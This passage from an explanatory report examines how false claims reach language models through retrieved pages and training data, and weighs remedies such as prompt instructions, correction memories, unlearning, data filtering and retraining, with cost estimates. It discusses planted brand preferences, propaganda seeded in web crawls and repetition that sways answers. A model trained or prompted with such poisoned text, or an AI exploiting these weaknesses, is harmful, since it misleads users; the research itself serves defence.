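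Repetition reversed this ranking, and the number of copies mattered much more than the number of people who supported the claim. When the prompt contained the social media user's table twice and the government's once, all 13 models favored the social media version. The preference shifted by an average of 30.0 points when the same user supplied both copies, and by 33.9 points when two users did. When a single copy carried both users' names, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favored the government's table.

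This is a serious weakness for search systems, which may retrieve several copies of the same false claim. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would have solved the problem in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues caution that this would be harder with real pages, which can repeat a claim in different words.

The experiment was much simpler than a real search, because the models chose between two equally plausible answers without any step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers added an option to decline, most models rarely used it, although nothing in the tables showed which fact was right. A page that recommends eating rocks also contradicts much of what a model has learned, so repeating the page might have less effect.

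### Telling the model to be careful

Schuster and colleagues tried instructing the models to judge the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original ranking. They reduced the effect more, by up to 79.2%, when they combined a similar instruction with fine-tuning of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, but the fine-tuning changed the model's weights.

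*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) found that asking models for balance made little difference. The researchers gave models pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They measured the proportion of claims in the answers that some pages supported and others contradicted. Acknowledging both sides would lower this proportion. For GPT-5.4-Mini, it was 51.3% with an ordinary prompt and 50.2% with the strongest request for balance. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 53.9% to 55.8%.

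For satire, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to treat the article as the work of an unreliable narrator. They also had another model label sentences, for instance as exaggerated. With the unreliable-narrator instruction, the labels had almost no effect on how well the models explained the joke. Across both prompts, the labels made the models worse at identifying the joke's real target in 14 of 16 comparisons, apparently because the models ignored real events mentioned in exaggerated sentences. Every article in the test was satire. A search system also handles ordinary news, so it would have to recognize satire first or give the same instruction for ordinary news too.

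### Keeping corrections in an external memory

An external memory stores corrections as text, such as "Bixonimania is an invented disease". When a user asks a question, the system looks for matching corrections and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues found that this kind of retrieval beat every weight-editing method they tested.

A bare correction may not be enough, so some systems add worked examples, a method called in-context knowledge editing. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of example. For the bridge, one would state that it opened in 1931, another would give the same answer to a reworded question, and a third would give the unchanged opening year of a different bridge. A small trained program chose the examples and their order, while the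 language model's weights stayed fixed.

With this method, Llama-3.2-3B gave the new answer 91.1% of the time, and 77.7% when the researchers reworded the question. It kept the right answer for only 63.4% of neighbouring facts, compared with 41.0% under an earlier method that rewarded only successful edits. A correction in the prompt can therefore disturb other answers much as a weight edit can, but only while it is in the prompt. The system can avoid most of this damage by adding each correction only to the questions that need it.

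It is hard to tell which questions need a correction when they don't name the false claim. Someone who asks about pink eyelids after long hours at a screen doesn't mention bixonimania, so the system may not find the correction. It could search the memory again after the model has drafted an answer, which would contain the name. Huang describes a similar method, RARR, which looks for evidence on the claims in a draft and revises those that conflict with it. Checking a draft this way takes extra time, and a revision can change what the answer was meant to convey. Asking the model to check its own draft without outside evidence is less reliable, because the check depends on the same weights that produced the draft.

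### The error left in the weights

None of these remedies removes a false claim that a model learned in training. The claim can return when a user turns off web search, when the search finds no good page, or when the system fails to match a correction to the question. A scientist who asks a chatbot to polish a methods section isn't asking about microscopy, so a memory of corrections that is searched using only the user's question would probably not stop the model from adding "vegetative electron microscopy".

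The corrections also apply only within one product, even though other products may use the same weights. Another company that uses the model through a developer interface doesn't get the chatbot's blocklists or memory unless the developer provides them, and anyone who downloads an open model gets only the weights.

Models also write training text for other models, as GPT-4o-mini did for Olmo 3. A model that has learned a false claim could put it into another model's training data, even if the company's own chatbot never states the claim.

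## What retraining fixes and what it costs

DFRLab found Russian propaganda in Common Crawl and said that once such text is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Graf and colleagues wrote more cautiously that mitigation "may require" retraining from scratch.

DFRLab didn't test any remedy, but its sentence claims both that nothing short of retraining works and that retraining does. The first claim is too strong if a fix only has to stop the false answer. In the experiment with false facts about famous people, unlearning restored 73% of the true answers. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning removed at least 85% of a planted brand preference in their two largest models. The first claim is more plausible if a fix must also last through later training. Whether retraining works depends on the new training data, because a model retrained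 on the same pages would learn the same error.

### Three ways to retrain

A developer can reset the weights to random numbers and repeat every stage of training without the false and joking pages. This is the most thorough option and the most expensive.

It can also resume from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If the developer recorded the order of the training text, it can return to the last checkpoint before the first bad page and repeat only what followed. The saving depends on how many bad pages there were. If $k$ of them were scattered at random through the run, the first one comes, on average, after this fraction of it:

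$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With one bad page, the developer can keep half of the training run on average. With ten it can keep 9%, and with 250 only 0.4%, so it has to redo almost the whole run.

Checkpoints save much more retraining when an error entered late. Olmo 3 trained on its Reddit quiz questions after 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. If the model had learned a joke from one of those questions, the Allen Institute could restart from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, repeat the last 150 to 200 billion tokens, about 3% of the total, and then redo post-training.

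Waiting for the next model adds the least cost, because the developer was already going to pay for that training run. But a new version number doesn't always mean new pretraining. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 in under a year, and only GPT-5.5 had a fully retrained base model. If so, a false claim learned in pretraining could have passed from one release to the next unless post-training changed it.

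Training can also be delayed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision to move its next model's pretraining from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, but anyone who wants an error removed from the training data has to wait longer.

### What a large training run costs

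The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that it used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

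$$\text{cost}=\frac{C}{F\times u\times 3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}$$

$C$ is the number of operations, $F$ is the most that one processor can do per second, and $u$ is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. For two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume that $F$ is $9.89\times10^{14}$, that $u$ is between 0.15 and 0.35 in pretraining, and that a processor-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. With $u$ at 0.25 and a price of $2, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion. The estimate falls to $0.6 billion with the highest $u$ and lowest price, and rises to $2.8 billion with the lowest $u$ and highest price.

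Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts lower estimates from Epoch's database, in which the most expensive run by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. These estimates spread the cost of the hardware over its useful life instead of using rental prices, which probably explains much of the difference. In 2024 Epoch AI predicted that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Retraining also emits greenhouse gases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent.

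Repeating a training run costs much less than developing the model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer that removes some pages and trains again can reuse its training recipe and skip most of that work. It would still have to repeat the post-training and safety tests, and it could not use the processors for its next model during the retraining.

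Smaller companies spend far less. Denain and Wu's figures imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs over roughly a year, and Z.ai about $27 million. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per training token. A small research model with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion training tokens would therefore need $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations, which would cost about $50,000 at the middle prices above. So "extremely expensive" fairly describes retraining a flagship chatbot, but not retraining every model.

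### Models that never trained on the text

Researchers can afford to retrain models of that size, and did so in the most thorough test of removing text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving the relevant text out for some of them.

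A large language model extracted the filter's key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the same pretraining filter, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only 4.96%. Running the classifier took 0.83% as many operations as training the model, and the whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

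The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer to a biology question separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the wording of the options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of other knowledge, common sense or reading. However, the models were modest, the researchers had not tried to make them competitive, and standard tests can miss subtle damage.

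The filtered models also resisted learning the subject later, even when the researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted text, to an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained that model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. For a false claim such as bad advice about pizza, the Wikipedia result matters more than resistance to a deliberate attack, because developers routinely update their models and few people would try to restore the claim.

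Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, either by deleting whole documents or by hiding only the medical words and phrases. When they hid words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Deleting documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the compute. The models trained without medical words and phrases scored near chance on medical exams and slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, but did as well as unfiltered models in other subjects.

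Filtering lasted longer than unlearning here too, though the size of the advantage depended on how the data was filtered. The unlearning method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on a topic. A model trained with medical phrases hidden needed 13 times as much text to learn medicine as an unfiltered model needed to relearn it after RMU. A model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

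Hiding part of a page could work for errors in readers' comments, since the rest of the page would stay in the training data. But both experiments removed everything about a subject, including what was true, so neither shows what happens when a developer removes only false statements.

Removing text also doesn't supply the right answer. When asked about health, Rathi and Radford's filtered models often wrote nonsense and sometimes made fluent but false claims, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

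A developer could train the new model to decline such questions. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical phrases hidden then refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions. But simple classifiers had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease using the filtered models' internal activity, so it may be hard to teach such a model to refuse questions about one missing disease and not another.

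O'Brien and colleagues also had a model rewrite the biology documents with false information and mixed the rewritten versions into the final stage of training, but this worked no better than filtering alone. They suspect that rewriting each document separately failed to produce a coherent set of beliefs, which agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that documents need to be consistent. A developer who adds corrections to a retraining run should probably base them all on a single account of the facts.

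Retraining doesn't prevent errors that come from a search, because a model can still use text that the search adds to its prompt. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

### A topic is easier to filter than a falsehood

The biology filter worked partly because the subject has its own vocabulary. A word such as "pathogen" marks a document as worth checking, whereas a joke about pizza uses the same words as a recipe. Rathi and Radford's classifier could also use the surrounding sentence to tell whether "virus" referred to a disease or a computer program, but the sentence often doesn't help a classifier judge whether a claim is true.

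O'Brien and colleagues could also accept losing some harmless biology text to avoid missing dangerous text, so they deleted about one document in twelve. But a developer removing a false claim needs to keep the other pages on the subject, because they contain the right answer.

A defined topic also gives the developer something to test against. O'Brien and colleagues tested with an existing set of documents and questions that had cost over $200,000 to make. Falsehood and irony occur in every subject, so a comparable set for them would have no natural limit.

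O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, perhaps because they had seen too little toxic text to recognize it. By this reasoning, bixonimania is a good candidate for filtering because it has a distinctive name and few sources, but removing jokes from the training data would not stop a model from taking other jokes literally, since that is a general weakness.

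A broad filter may also discard useful text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped some of the larger models. For an entire 240-trillion-token collection, training long enough for the unfiltered text to do best would take about $10^{30}$ operations by their estimate, roughly 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training, so filtering still makes sense for now.

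The researchers mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, not whether the models' answers were true, and they name false statements in otherwise good text as an exception. They expect a model to learn the wrong capital if enough documents state that the capital of France is Copenhagen.

To see how common such text is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords from exam questions and had GPT-5-mini classify the matching pages. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy, the averages were 2.03 and 0.14. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one in all four subjects tested. This brief check suggests that, outside data voids, a model can usually learn textbook facts correctly without a filter for falsehood.

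### How a retrained model can repeat an error

New training runs have not removed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues found that it persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and also appeared in Claude 3.5. Anthropic trained Claude without OpenAI's weights, so Claude probably learned the phrase from some of the same pages or from later copies.

The evidence from Snoswell and colleagues shows that repeating pretraining on web text is not enough to remove an error when nobody has looked for its source. They also suggest that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI models, but this doesn't follow, because there is no sign that either company removed the pages before training.

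Even a developer who looks for the source can miss small pieces of text inside unrelated pages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents, although its developers meant to train it on English. Rathi and Radford also found that mislabelled text makes filtering less effective. Lowering the threshold for removal can compensate, but it also removes more good text.

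Newer crawls bring in new copies of an error. Common Crawl held far more Pravda pages in late 2025 than a year earlier, so a developer that retrained on the later crawl without blocking those pages could end up with more Russian propaganda in its data than before. The developer could reuse the older crawl, but the new model would lack a year of news.

Reports about an error also add copies of it. Snoswell and colleagues' article repeats "vegetative electron microscopy" many times to explain that it is nonsense. A model trained on such articles might learn the explanation, or it might only become more likely to produce the phrase.

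Text written by older models can also pass an error to a new model, even after the original web page is gone. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. GLM-5 may have learned this error from Claude's answers or from AI-written text on the web.

Some errors, most clearly outdated facts, disappear between generations of models. The model that named Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics would be replaced by one trained on coverage of the 2024 Games in Paris. Nobody has to delete the old articles, because thousands of new ones contain the new answer. Newer models also score better on TruthfulQA, but better training data is only one possible cause.

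Retraining may correct famous hoaxes in the same way it corrects outdated facts. Most recent articles about bixonimania explain that a researcher invented it, so a model trained on them could learn that it is fake even if the original blog posts remained in the data. Testing this would mean comparing answers about bixonimania from base models trained before and after those articles appeared, with web search off. Retraining wouldn't correct an obscure error this way, because nobody has written about it.

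### One wrong fact, a thousand or an unknown number

Retraining takes almost the same amount of compute however many errors the developer wants to remove, whereas training on corrections takes more for each additional error. The table makes a rough comparison between Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents for one claim. Together with the ordinary web pages mixed in, those documents would come to about 40 million tokens if both kinds were equally long.

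| Errors to correct | Training on synthetic documents | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| One | $16 to $80 for the documents, plus 0.0007% of the pretraining tokens | A full run, after finding the pages behind one claim |
| A thousand | $16,000 to $80,000 for the documents, plus 0.7% of the pretraining tokens | A full run, after finding the pages behind a thousand claims |
| An unknown number | Impossible until somebody identifies the claims | A full run, useful only if a general filter catches the errors |

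Retraining a flagship model to fix one wrong fact makes no financial sense. The developer can correct the current model or block the answer, and remove the pages containing the error before the next planned training run. Searching for those pages by a distinctive phrase costs very little, though someone still has to read the results.

Retraining is still far more expensive than synthetic documents when there are a thousand errors to fix. If a run costs $500 million, each correction costs $500,000, thousands of times as much as with synthetic documents. The two methods would use the same number of training tokens only at about 150,000 claims. Side effects would probably become a problem long before that, as they do with repeated weight edits. A developer with a thousand errors might therefore have a reason to retrain despite the expense, to protect the model's other abilities.

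An immediate retrain is hardest to justify when the number of errors is unknown, because the developer doesn't know which pages to leave out. General improvements to the data, such as separating readers' comments from articles and keeping the names of satirical sites, add little to the cost of a run already planned. They would reduce some unnoticed errors, but the developer would still have to test the new model's answers to find the rest.
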